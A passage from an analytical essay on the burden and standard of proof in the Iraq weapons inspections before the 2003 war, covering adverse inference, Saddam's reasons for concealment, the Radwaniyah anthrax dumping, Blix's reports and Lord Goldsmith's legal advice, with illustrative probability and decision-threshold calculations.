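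Ritter's test of what counts as meaningful is also narrower than the danger that worried governments, because it measures only military usefulness. A few hundred mustard shells might not change a battle, but they could kill many people in a city, and a small amount of anthrax would be enough for a terrorist attack.

He was largely right about Iraq's stockpiles, judging by what the ISG found. But his argument depended on monitoring, which Iraq did not have when he wrote. He acknowledged that nobody could be sure what had happened since the inspectors left, yet said there was "absolutely no reason" to believe that Iraq could have meaningfully rebuilt any of its prohibited capabilities. Iraq did work on prohibited missiles during those years, though with modest results.

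### The Amorim panel and residual uncertainty

The UN panel under Celso Amorim had taken a more cautious approach the year before. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer) reports that 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. In his *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) sent the Security Council the panel's report, which accepted that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when inspectors try to prove that a whole country has no easily hidden items. The panel left the Council to make the policy judgement of how much uncertainty to accept.

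The panel noted that further investigation of the past might be bringing diminishing returns and reaching an impasse. It recommended combining the remaining disarmament work with stronger monitoring, which would have to be more intrusive the more questions Iraq left open. In effect, inspectors would make up for their doubts about old weapons by improving their chances of catching new production.

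Monitoring cannot settle every doubt about old weapons. Inspectors who regularly visit a vaccine plant will not find a tank of anthrax buried elsewhere in 1991. The panel acknowledged that UNSCOM had not designed its monitoring to search for hidden weapons, because it had expected Iraq to declare and surrender them all first. The panel therefore wanted the same inspectors to both monitor sites and search for hidden weapons. It also recognised that Iraq could make biological agents quickly and in large amounts with simple equipment, so even strong monitoring might miss new production.

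Inspectors who accept some uncertainty may also be tempted to stop too early. Blix agreed that a "residue of uncertainty" would always remain, but he told Pomper and Kerr that so much was unaccounted for in 2003 that the inspectors were still relatively far from the point where only that residue was left. Better records or more interviews could have removed some of the doubt.

The panel's plan also needed inspectors in Iraq and a Council willing to support them for years. While Iraq kept the inspectors out, the stronger monitoring could not begin. Blix, who did not oppose long-term containment, conceded that the Council might eventually tire of it and become less vigilant.

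## What Iraq's silence and false statements proved

Neither searches nor material balances could settle whether Iraq still had weapons, so governments also judged Iraq by its behaviour. It had lied to inspectors for years, hidden documents from them and turned them away from buildings. Many people concluded from this that Iraq still had something to hide.

Lawyers call this reasoning an adverse inference, which means treating a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt its case. Suppose a worker claims that her employer underpaid her, and the employer refuses to show the payroll records. The refusal counts against him because he has the records, would normally show them if he had paid her properly, and has no other apparent reason to keep them private. His failure to produce them would mean nothing if they had burned in an accidental fire. It would mean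 little if they also showed that he had cheated on his taxes, because he might then hide them even if he had paid her in full.

Iraq still had witnesses and some documents in 2002, but it could not produce the records it had destroyed in 1991. Destroying them was suspicious, but it mainly shows what officials wanted to hide in 1991, when they were denying that the weapons existed. Iraq also had a reason to avoid giving an honest account of its weapons, whether or not any were left, because doing so would have exposed years of false declarations.

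### The Corfu Channel case

In its 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice considered what to infer when one state controls the evidence. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania but could not prove who had laid the mines.

The court refused to conclude that Albania must have known about the mines just because it controlled the waters, and it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But it recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, so it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". The court found that Albania must have known, because Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and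 naval experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines so close to shore.

Britain had also withheld evidence, citing naval secrecy when it refused to hand over some of its orders to its warships. The court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed.

By the same approach, governments could have used circumstantial evidence to argue that Iraq had weapons, since they could not search the country freely. They would still have needed facts that ruled out other explanations, as the position of the lookouts did in Albania. But Britain was trying to prove that Albania had done wrong, whereas the Security Council required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. Iraq's silence could therefore leave it in breach of Resolution 1441 even if nobody could infer from the silence that weapons existed.

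### How strong the inference is

The strength of an adverse inference depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a state with weapons is to withhold evidence with how likely a state without them is to do the same:

odds after = odds before × P(withholds | weapons) / P(withholds | no weapons)

The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose the odds that a state has weapons start even, and a state with weapons would withhold evidence 95% of the time. If a disarmed state would do so only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, so withholding evidence raises the odds that the state has weapons to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. If a disarmed state would withhold evidence 60% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.6 and the probability rises to just 61%. The table also shows the results for someone who starts out 90% sure that the state has weapons.

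| Chance that a disarmed state would withhold | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 90% |

A lie about weapons is evidence that a state has them only if a disarmed state would probably have told the truth. It is not enough that a state with hidden weapons would almost certainly lie about them.

Repeated refusals and lies add much to the evidence that Iraq had weapons only if they have separate causes. Suppose Iraq refused ten times, and each refusal was 1.6 times as likely if it had weapons as if it did not. If the refusals were independent, they would turn even odds into about 100 to 1. If the same fear caused all ten, the last nine would add very little. Iraq made many of its false statements between 1991 and 1995 for the same reason, to maintain its original denial that it had biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

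### Keeping Iran in doubt

Saddam recorded many of his meetings with senior advisers, and coalition forces captured the recordings in 2003. They are some of the best evidence of why a largely disarmed Iraq kept hiding things. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of why threats succeed or fail, draws on them in a chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*. The chapter also notes that President George W. Bush was still puzzled years later about why Saddam would "subject himself to a war he will almost certainly lose" if he had no banned weapons.

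In captivity, Saddam told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing and deterred, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. An account published by CBS News adds that he expected the CIA to discover that the weapons were gone and the United States to then lift the sanctions, leaving him free to rearm. The account's writer believed him because Saddam expected to be executed and wanted his life story told. But if Saddam was thinking about his place in history, he also had a reason to present a disastrous failure as a deliberate strategy.

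The plan Saddam described could work only if American intelligence discovered a secret that Iran did not. It also fits poorly with Iraq's public claim that it had no banned weapons left. In a 1998 recording, Saddam told his advisers he was afraid they might think Iraq still had hidden chemical weapons, and insisted that it had "nothing; not even one screw". If his advisers might have had doubts, Iran could well have had them too, and Saddam may have found this useful, but he was trying to remove the doubt, at least among his advisers.

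Pauly found no new evidence for the Iran explanation in the captured records. He argues that there is no need to bring in Iran, since the records already show that Iraqi officials feared more punishment if they admitted the full extent of their past programmes. Some officials later told the ISG that Iraq had kept weapons in the spring of 1991 because it feared Iran. That fear explains keeping the weapons then more convincingly than it explains hiding their absence for the next 12 years.

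### Protecting Saddam's bodyguards

Inspectors who looked for hidden documents were also looking into Saddam's personal security, because the Special Republican Guard, which had hidden many of the weapons papers, also helped protect him. After Husayn Kamil's defection in 1995, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had concealed its programmes, and asked to visit more military sites and presidential palaces. It wanted to know which units had moved the documents, who gave the orders and where the units were based, information that anyone planning a coup or an assassination would also have wanted.

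Saddam had good reason to worry about this. The CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him in the mid-1990s, and by early 1998 Iraq knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. The CIA later concluded that Iraqi leaders saw UNSCOM's new investigation as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for removing the regime. Pauly accepts that Iraq came to see the inspectors' demands as a threat to Saddam's rule, but finds this explanation strongest for the late 1990s, especially after 1998.

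Concern for Saddam's safety explains why Iraq kept inspectors out of sites much better than it explains why Iraq lied about where it had destroyed its biological agents. A refusal to open a palace in 1997 was weak evidence of weapons, because a disarmed Iraq would probably have refused as well. But Iraq had lied about its biological weapons for years before UNSCOM started these inspections. When inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq let inspectors into almost every site promptly but still did not give them a convincing account of its anthrax.

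### The cheater's dilemma

By the mid-1990s, Iraq seemed likely to suffer whether it lied or confessed. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) says the leaders expected new admissions to make sanctions relief less likely, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leaders also could not rely on their subordinates to carry out their decisions. In Pauly's summary of her argument, officials feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it.

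In a recording from May 1995, Tariq Aziz, by then deputy prime minister, advised Saddam to admit that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme. He said that UNSCOM's latest report had frustrated Russia and France, which could not defend such a large gap in Iraq's account. Kamil warned that Iraq also had an undeclared nuclear problem. If Iraq settled only the biological question, he expected the missiles to come up the next day and the nuclear programme the day after. He still advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied having put agents into weapons.

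Kamil fled the following month, and Iraq then disclosed much more because it assumed he would reveal it anyway. According to the CIA's later review, the UN had not suspected some of what Iraq now admitted about its biological bombs, warheads and spray tanks, and these admissions made the UN deeply suspicious of future Iraqi declarations. Iraq's leaders had feared that disclosing more would have this effect.

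Pauly builds on this explanation but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. He argues that the governments pressing Iraq did not understand why it feared confessing before 1995, and did not recognise that it was more open afterwards. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it affects what might have worked. Frightened leaders would have needed a believable promise from other governments, rather than the protection from their own government that frightened subordinates would have needed.

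### The assurance dilemma and the end of sanctions

A threat works only if its target believes that complying will prevent the punishment. Pauly argues that governments often undermine this belief when they make their threats more convincing, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. Three worries can make a target expect punishment even if it complies, and all three applied to Iraq: that the threatening government has other demands, that another government may punish it anyway, and that a confession will reveal new offences.

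In August 1991 Saddam was already complaining that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. This was not quite true, since Iraq still had its anthrax plant at Al Hakam and its hidden documents. But his frustration appears genuine, since he was talking to his own advisers. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring after resisting it for two years. The CIA later judged that Iraq had hoped this would end the sanctions immediately. In early 1995, when UNSCOM returned to questions about missile purchases, Saddam objected that a file was not closed if people then started looking for its key.

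After 1995, Saddam Hussein repeatedly told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Charles Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Tariq Aziz gave him the same explanation after the war. Duelfer thought nobody should have been surprised when Iraq chose to do without the inspectors.

American officials gave Iraq good reason for this belief. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq complied on weapons. She also called for "a change in Iraq's government". The sanctions could be lifted only if the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and the United States could veto that decision. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to overthrow Saddam's government.

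Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998, two months before the Iraq Liberation Act passed, so the act cannot explain that decision, although Albright's speech might. Officials who worked on the issue also confirm that sanctions relief was unlikely. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that its strategy depended on a credible prospect of ending sanctions, but that lifting them was politically impossible for American leaders. Lee Feinstein, who worked on policy planning at the State Department, recalled that Congress would have attacked the administration for easing them much.

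By ruling out relief, the United States made Iraq's silence weaker evidence of weapons. A disarmed state that expected no relief from a full confession would probably keep quiet, because confessing would expose its past lies and gain it nothing. A state with hidden weapons would keep quiet too, so silence would be about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to one).

Pauly uses Kamil's defection to test his explanation. After the defection, Iraqi leaders assumed that inspectors would learn their secrets, so they had less to lose by confessing and disclosed far more. Iraq had done the same on a smaller scale in 1991, when it admitted to nuclear sites after inspectors presented evidence about them. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat" and took it as a sign of bad faith. Pauly attributes it to the government's fear of volunteering anything new. The pattern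 fits both readings, because a state protecting a hidden arsenal would also admit only what inspectors already knew.

The assurance dilemma does not explain everything Iraq did. Iraq made its first false declarations in April 1991, when its leaders expected the sanctions to end soon. In 2002 Saddam let the inspectors return although he had less reason than ever to expect relief, which Pauly acknowledges his theory does not predict. Duelfer's article suggests a different reason for Iraq's defiance before then. By the summer of 2001 the sanctions were falling apart and Iraqi trade was recovering, so Saddam may have thought he could escape the sanctions without disclosing anything.

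Duelfer and Pauly also disagree about whether more cooperation could have saved Saddam. Duelfer thinks the momentum for an invasion would probably have faded if Iraq had freely accepted inspectors in 2002, when Saddam was still holding out for a commitment to lift the sanctions. Pauly doubts that anything would have worked, because Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. By February 2003 some Iraqi officials also thought cooperation would not help. Husam Amin, who ran the agency that dealt with the inspectors, told Hans Blix that war was coming and that nothing either of them did would stop it.

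### The anthrax at Radwaniyah

The best-documented case of a disarmed Iraq hiding evidence involves the anthrax that worried inspectors in 2003. Rihab Taha, who ran the work on bacterial agents, told the ISG after the invasion that in April 1991 staff from Al Hakam took some of the plant's anthrax and botulinum toxin to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, about 30 kilometres west of Baghdad. The material was supposed to go back to Al Hakam for disposal, but her staff instead treated the anthrax with chemicals to kill it and dumped it on the ground near the bungalow.

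The dumping ground at Radwaniyah was within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces, and barracks of the Special Republican Guard surrounded it. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist and former UN inspector who took part in the ISG's interrogations, dated the dumping to July 1991, when orders came to destroy all biological agents. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995. After admitting to one, it told the UN that it had destroyed all its bulk agent at Al Hakam, and Taha and her colleagues kept quiet about Radwaniyah.

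Fox News (2015), in a report first published in 2005, says Taha could have told the inspectors about Radwaniyah in early 2003 but stayed silent. Blix had put anthrax high on his list of unresolved issues, and in February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the gap in Iraq's figures to the Security Council as "evidence, not conjecture".

*Biological Warfare* gives two reasons why the staff hid the dumping. They were too frightened to tell the regime that they had dumped anthrax so close to a palace, even though they had deactivated it. They also thought that changing their account would only complicate matters with the UN and would not affect the material balance.

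The second reason was a serious misjudgement. A different disposal site might have left the total unchanged, but UNMOVIC had rejected Iraq's account largely because of the location. Taha's story supports UNMOVIC's doubts about Al Hakam, but not its presumption that the anthrax had survived. "We knew there was a lie," Barton said, "but we jumped to the wrong conclusions."

Saddam may not have known the truth either. The ISG had evidence that Taha's superior, Ahmad Murtada, knew about the dumping, though he denied it. It could not establish whether Amin, Amir al-Sa'adi or the leadership's committee on inspections knew. Drawing an adverse inference assumes that a state is a single party that knows what evidence it has and decides whether to share it. In the Radwaniyah case, staff were hiding evidence from their own government, so even a sincere order from Saddam to disclose everything might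 not have produced it.

The fear of punishment and the belief that a correction would only cause trouble both fit the cheater's dilemma closely. The case does not support the idea that Iraq was trying to deter Iran, since Taha's staff were hiding a mistake rather than carrying out a strategy.

Taha was in American custody when she told this story, and she had lied to inspectors for years. The UN inspectors called her account perhaps the most important new information on Iraq's biological weapons and suggested testing the soil to confirm it. The dumping at Radwaniyah explains one lie, but the ISG did not establish how much anthrax her staff had dumped, so Iraq's anthrax was still not fully accounted for.

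### Concealment with something behind it

Some of what Iraq concealed still existed. From 1992 to 1994 Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam while telling inspectors it was a civilian factory. The ISG judged that Iraq wanted to preserve its ability to make biological weapons until late 1995, when the economy was close to collapse and discovery would have ruined its chances of sanctions relief. Anyone who concluded from Iraq's evasions before then that it was protecting a weapons capability was right. One official also kept some of the biological weapons programme's seed stocks, the bacteria needed to start a new culture, until the ISG recovered them after the invasion.

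The CIA later concluded that major concealment ended in 1995, but the ISG judged that Iraq hid documents from 1998 to 2003. The most serious example is a reported order in late 2002, weeks before the inspectors returned, to gather papers on discrepancies in Iraq's munitions figures so that the intelligence service could hide or dispose of them.

If the report of this order is accurate, the case for an adverse inference was strong, because Iraq had documents that dealt with the disputed numbers. An inspector who learned of the order at the time would have been justified in thinking it more likely that weapons remained. But a disarmed Iraq also had a reason to hide these documents, because any unexplained difference would have increased the quantity unaccounted for. The air force document that inspectors found in 1998 had already added thousands of bombs to that quantity. The hidden documents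 may have been as damaging as Iraq feared without showing that any weapons remained.

### How the CIA read Iraqi behaviour

The CIA's postwar review of its own reasoning, *Misreading Intentions* (January 2006), concluded that Iraq had been trying to tell the truth after Kamil's defection, though clumsily and while saving face, and that analysts had missed the change. The CIA released a heavily redacted version in 2012, after the National Security Archive had sought it for six years.

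The clearest example was Iraq's handover of documents at Kamil's chicken farm, which the CIA later saw as a genuine attempt at disclosure. When it happened, Iraq's moves towards openness "seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal evidence" of banned programmes, according to passages quoted by Time. Analysts did not spend enough time considering whether Iraq had changed and whether its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate", as another passage quoted by PJ Media (2012) puts it.

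The analysts' reaction in 1995 was partly reasonable. The documents proved that Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons effort, so earlier inspections that found nothing now counted for less. But a government was also more likely to hand over such documents if it was giving up concealment. Analysts gave full weight to what the documents revealed about the past and almost none to what the handover might mean for the future. After that, they counted further admissions against Iraq because these showed it had been lying, and they counted silence against it because this suggested it still was.

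The study attributes much of this to Iraq's record. The CIA wrote that once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge weighs heavily in an analyst's judgement. This is true, but it is also convenient for an intelligence agency, because it puts much of the blame on the target. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and few good human sources there, so analysts had little new information to challenge their assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed to other possible errors unrelated to Iraqi lies. Analysts may have failed to track the decay of old chemical and biological agents, and may have assumed that Iraq's capabilities kept growing whatever the inspectors did.

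Iraqi officials made a similar mistake about the inspectors. Because UNSCOM kept asking about the same missing items after years of answers, they inferred that the questions were an excuse to keep the sanctions. The CIA reported that captured scientists were surprised when a former American inspector questioned them about the old material balances after the war, because they had thought nobody really wanted the answers.

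## How much proof was enough, and who decided

The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq without saying how strong the evidence had to be, so even an Iraqi official who wanted to satisfy the inspectors could not have known when he had done enough. The same burden can come with a high or a low standard of proof. In English courts, a prosecutor and a creditor suing over a debt both normally have the burden, but the prosecutor must make the jury sure of guilt, while the creditor only has to show that the debt is more likely than not to exist.

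Governments had to decide whether to accept Iraq's claim that it had disarmed and whether to go to war, and these decisions called for different standards of proof. Suppose inspectors will close a file only if the probability that weapons remain is below 5%, and a government will go to war only if that probability is above 75%. If the probability is 40%, neither standard is met, and the sensible response is something in between, such as more inspections or continued sanctions.

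### When to act on uncertain evidence

A simple rule shows where the threshold for acting should be. Let p be the probability that a state is violating an agreement. Let C1 be the cost of acting against a state that is in fact complying, and C2 the cost of sparing one that is in fact violating. Acting is a mistake only if the state is complying, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1. Holding back is a mistake only if the state is violating, so its expected cost is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when:

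p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides and dividing by C1 + C2 gives:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The table applies the rule to two governments that agree on the evidence and put p at 0.4. The costs are invented.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting against a compliant state (C1) | 60 | 20 |
| Cost of sparing a violator (C2) | 20 | 180 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.10 |
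| Expected cost of acting | 36 | 12 |
| Expected cost of holding back | 8 | 72 |
| Better choice | Hold back | Act |

The two governments disagree because A fears a needless war more than hidden weapons, while B fears hidden weapons more. Neither has misread the evidence, so discussing it further may not lead them to agree.

If acting means war, C2 must account for the people a war would kill even when the state is guilty. Let W be the harm the war would do and V the harm the weapons would do, and suppose the war would prevent all of V. Sparing a violator then allows V but avoids W, so C2 is V − W. C1 is W, so the threshold is W / V. A government that expects the war to do half as much harm as the weapons should be more than 50% sure the state is guilty before it fights. If the war would do more harm than the weapons, the government should not fight even if it is certain.

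The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. In early 2003 governments could have chosen several more months of inspections, which might have raised or lowered p. Waiting makes sense if the new evidence could change the decision and the danger would not grow much in the meantime.

### The declaration of December 2002

Iraq submitted its declaration on 7 December 2002, although UNMOVIC's working document of 6 March 2003 misdates it to November. The declaration had about 12,000 pages, including a main part of about 3,000, according to UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002).

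The inspectors gave the Council their first assessment of Iraq's declaration on 19 December. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, reported that it contained little significant new information on banned weapons and little new evidence. The biological part was essentially a reorganised version of a September 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts drew mainly on declarations from 1996. Iraq did explain more about what had happened to its chemical ingredients and gave a good deal of information about recent missile work.

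Iraq had also left out a table of imported growth media that it gave the Amorim panel in 1999. In January Blix said the omission looked deliberate, because someone had renumbered the pages. He also said the media could have produced about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The missing table was a clear omission under paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, though a strange one, since the UN already had a copy.

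Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons. In most cases the inspectors had no information that contradicted Iraq's account, and the issue remained open only because Iraq had not supported it. In a few cases, including anthrax, they had evidence against it.

The United States reached a much firmer conclusion the same day. In *Full Text Of Powell's Iraq Speech*, Powell (2002) said that the gaps were "material omissions" and amounted to "another material breach". He said the burden remained on Iraq to prove whether it had weapons, and that "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise." This made the American starting point clear, but not what proof would be enough.

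Some of Powell's examples were weaker than he suggested. He said that inspectors had concluded Iraq could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax, then criticised the declaration for omitting "this stockpile", treating an estimate of what Iraq could have made as a stockpile that existed. He also said that Iraq had failed to declare its mobile biological weapons units. The ISG later found no such units, so an honest declaration would also have omitted them.

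Powell did not treat the breach as grounds for immediate war. He left the other Council members to decide whether to call it a breach, and said the US government would see whether more evidence could show that Iraq had missed its last chance.

### Blix's reports and the final weeks

Blix came closest to giving Iraq a standard of proof on 9 January, when he said that inspectors could not close a file without evidence that gave "a high degree of assurance" (Blix, 2003, *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*). He said that a court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence that it no longer has any. As evidence, he suggested budgets, letters of credit, transport notes, records of production and destruction, and interviews with people who had not been intimidated.

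That was a reasonable standard for closing a file, though Blix did not specify how much of this evidence each issue required. Failure to meet it did not establish that Iraq had weapons. Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no "smoking gun" and that he was not asserting that banned items existed. If the evidence fell short, he said, inspectors would conclude that the absence of an item was "not assured".

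Blix's next report, on 27 January, was harsher. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he described "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the date it claimed to have destroyed it. Inspectors had found papers on the laser enrichment of uranium in a scientist's home, and Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding documents this way. UNMOVIC had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad, and none would talk without an Iraqi official in the room.

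After the war, Blix told Pomper and Kerr that the anthrax was the only case in which UNMOVIC came very close to asserting that something remained. He went through the evidence with his scientists, decided that it was "not compelling", and did not say that the anthrax existed. By the time he spoke to Pomper and Kerr, he was also less sure about the scientist's papers, which could have been part of a wider policy of concealment or simply work the scientist had taken home.

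On 5 February Powell presented American intelligence to the Council, but France, Russia and China still wanted inspections to continue. Blix and ElBaradei reported on 14 February that Iraq was cooperating more, though not enough.

The dispute over the Al Samud II missile moved faster than the others because the missile could be checked against a numerical range limit, and Iraq's own declarations showed that it had exceeded that limit in 13 flights. UNMOVIC banned the missile in February, and Iraq began destroying its stock under supervision on 1 March. Governments could still draw opposite conclusions, because the episode showed both that inspectors could find and remove banned weapons without a war and that Iraq had built such weapons under sanctions and given them up only when an invasion was close.

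By then two plans were before the Council. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. France and Russia replied the same day with a memorandum, which the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* summarises. The two countries saw "no evidence" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, but agreed that its cooperation was not yet fully satisfactory and that inspections could not go on indefinitely. They wanted a list of clearly defined disarmament tasks and a progress report 120 days after the list's adoption. Both sides accepted that Iraq had not met its burden, but they disagreed about what should follow.

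Blix told the Council on 7 March that resolving the key remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years, even if Iraq cooperated actively. The three sponsors responded that day with a deadline of 17 March. Under their new draft, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq "will have failed" to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by then that Iraq was cooperating fully and handing over all its banned weapons and all information about past destruction.

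This draft would have made the burden on Iraq much heavier. Normally, the Council needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member to find a breach. The draft would instead have required those votes to find that Iraq was complying. If that required a formal decision, the United States could have blocked it alone. The draft also gave Iraq ten days for work that Blix expected to take months, and did not explain how a state could hand over weapons it did not have.

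The sponsors could not find enough votes. On 17 March the United States abandoned the draft, although President Bush had said 11 days earlier that he wanted a vote whatever the outcome. The UN announced that it would withdraw the inspectors, and Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

More time might not have produced the proof Blix wanted. He told Pomper and Kerr that interviews would have been the most promising source of evidence, but that many items might still have been unaccounted for. He expected that containment would then have continued, which Washington did not want.

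### Who could find a breach

The Council authorized the inspectors to monitor Iraq and report on its compliance, but not to enforce anything (Tierney 2008, *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*), so the decision to go to war was not theirs. All five permanent members agreed that the inspectors could declare Iraq fully compliant, but the inspectors never did. The members disagreed about who could act if Iraq failed to comply.

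The United States held that whether Iraq was in material breach was an objective fact that any government could assess for itself. When the Council adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador said that it did not prevent any state from enforcing UN resolutions on Iraq. France and Russia held that the use of force required another Council decision. According to the UN record of the meeting, Russia and China also stressed that only the inspectors could report violations, so an American finding like Powell's would not have been enough to start the process.

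Britain's position was the most awkward because its lawyers had long held that only the Council could determine that Iraq had broken the ceasefire, but its government was preparing to fight without a new resolution. The Attorney-General (2003), Lord Goldsmith, set out a possible legal basis for doing so in his advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March. In 1990, the Council had authorised force in Resolution 678 to expel Iraq from Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The British view was that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority, so a serious enough breach could revive it. Goldsmith accepted this argument in principle but noted that few academic lawyers did.

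The harder question was whether Resolution 1441 had already revived the authority to use force or whether the Council had to decide again. Paragraph 12 required the Council to meet and "consider" the situation after a report of a breach. Supporters of the American reading, that no further decision was needed, pointed out that the Council knew the difference between "consider" and "decide", and that France and Russia had proposed wording that expressly required a decision but did not get it. Opponents replied that paragraph 4 sent any breach to the Council "for assessment". They argued that if this assessment could not affect whether states were allowed to use force, the meeting would be a formality, and states could go to war even if an overwhelming majority of the Council objected.

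The negotiating history supports the American reading less than it first appears to. It shows that the Council did not agree to require a second decision, but that does not mean the Council agreed to do without one. American officials assured Goldsmith that France had understood what it was accepting. He found them sincere, but wrote that he had "very little hard evidence" apart from a couple of telegrams reporting admissions by French negotiators.

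The dispute mattered politically as well as legally. Tierney cites prewar polls in which Council approval raised support for military action from 10% to 56% in Canada and from 9% to 48% in Germany.

### From a "reasonable case" to a "better view"

Goldsmith's advice involved two separate questions of proof: how confident he had to be about the law and how strong the evidence against Iraq had to be.

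Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, changed his legal view considerably in four months. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* records that in November 2002 he told Blair's chief of staff he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal basis for going to war without a second resolution. By 7 March 2003, after hearing from British negotiators and American lawyers, he thought there was a "reasonable case" that war would be lawful without one. He still called a second resolution the safest course and warned that a court might well rule that one was required.

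Goldsmith's earlier advice was too uncertain for the people who would have to carry out the decision. On 11 March the head of the armed forces, Admiral Boyce, and the government's senior civil service lawyer asked for a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful. Two days later Goldsmith, who had previously found the argument only respectable, concluded that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful. According to the Iraq Inquiry, none of the ministers who had read the earlier advice asked him why he had changed his view.

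The Attorney-General had said that his argument would work only with "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", and that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant". He told Blair to consider "extremely carefully" whether, given UNMOVIC's latest reporting, the evidence was strong enough.

On 14 March Goldsmith's office wrote that this judgement was for the prime minister and asked him to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The reply repeated the wording of paragraph 4, with one mistake, and cited no evidence. On 17 March Goldsmith (2003) told Parliament, in a written answer of nine short steps, that it was "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply. He did not mention the inspectors' views or the doubts in his earlier advice.

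Blair could have pointed to real failings on Iraq's part. Blix had reported missing evidence and incomplete cooperation, and even France and Russia were not fully satisfied. This was ample evidence if any failure to cooperate was enough, as the United States maintained. But if the failure had to be serious enough to destroy the ceasefire, someone needed to weigh the gaps against Iraq's growing cooperation and the destruction of its missiles. The Iraq Inquiry found no sign that anyone did this for Blair, and found that he neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence. It could not tell what specific grounds he relied on.

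The inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that senior ministers should have examined the question together, using formal advice. The Cabinet received only the written answer, without the conflicting arguments in the advice of 7 March. The inquiry did not find that Goldsmith had misled the Cabinet, but said that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainties before they endorsed the war.

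The inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, which its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, said only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could resolve (Scottish Legal News, *Iraq Inquiry*). But he called the way the government reached its legal conclusion "far from satisfactory". The Solicitors Journal reported that he also said Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. The Independent's *Chilcot report* quotes his finding that Iraq posed "no imminent threat" in March 2003. On that finding, Britain would have risked little by waiting, which is a strong argument for having let the inspections continue.

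### Preventive war and the fear of a nuclear Iraq

A government that fears a weapon enough may rationally go to war on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that this explains the American decision. They think Washington mainly feared that Iraq would acquire a nuclear weapon. That would have caused a large and rapid shift in the balance of power, because the United States could no longer have threatened to overthrow Saddam.

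In their theory, a state that could perfectly detect its rival's weapons programme would never need to fight, because its threat to attack as soon as a programme began would deter the rival from starting one. War becomes possible when a programme might go unnoticed until it is too late. It becomes more likely as detection gets worse and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of war. This resembles the W / V threshold, with the shift in power as the main part of V.

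Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain why the United States went to war when it did, and why it attacked Iraq rather than North Korea. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced American leaders' confidence that intelligence would warn them in time, and made them more afraid of what Iraq might do with a bomb, such as give it to terrorists. North Korea's nuclear programme was real, but its conventional weapons could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies in a war. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because Washington already had few military options there.

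They connect the decision to the "one percent doctrine", a view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that the United States should treat a very unlikely but disastrous threat as if it were certain. The W / V rule supports acting on a 1% chance only if the harm would be more than 100 times the cost of the war.

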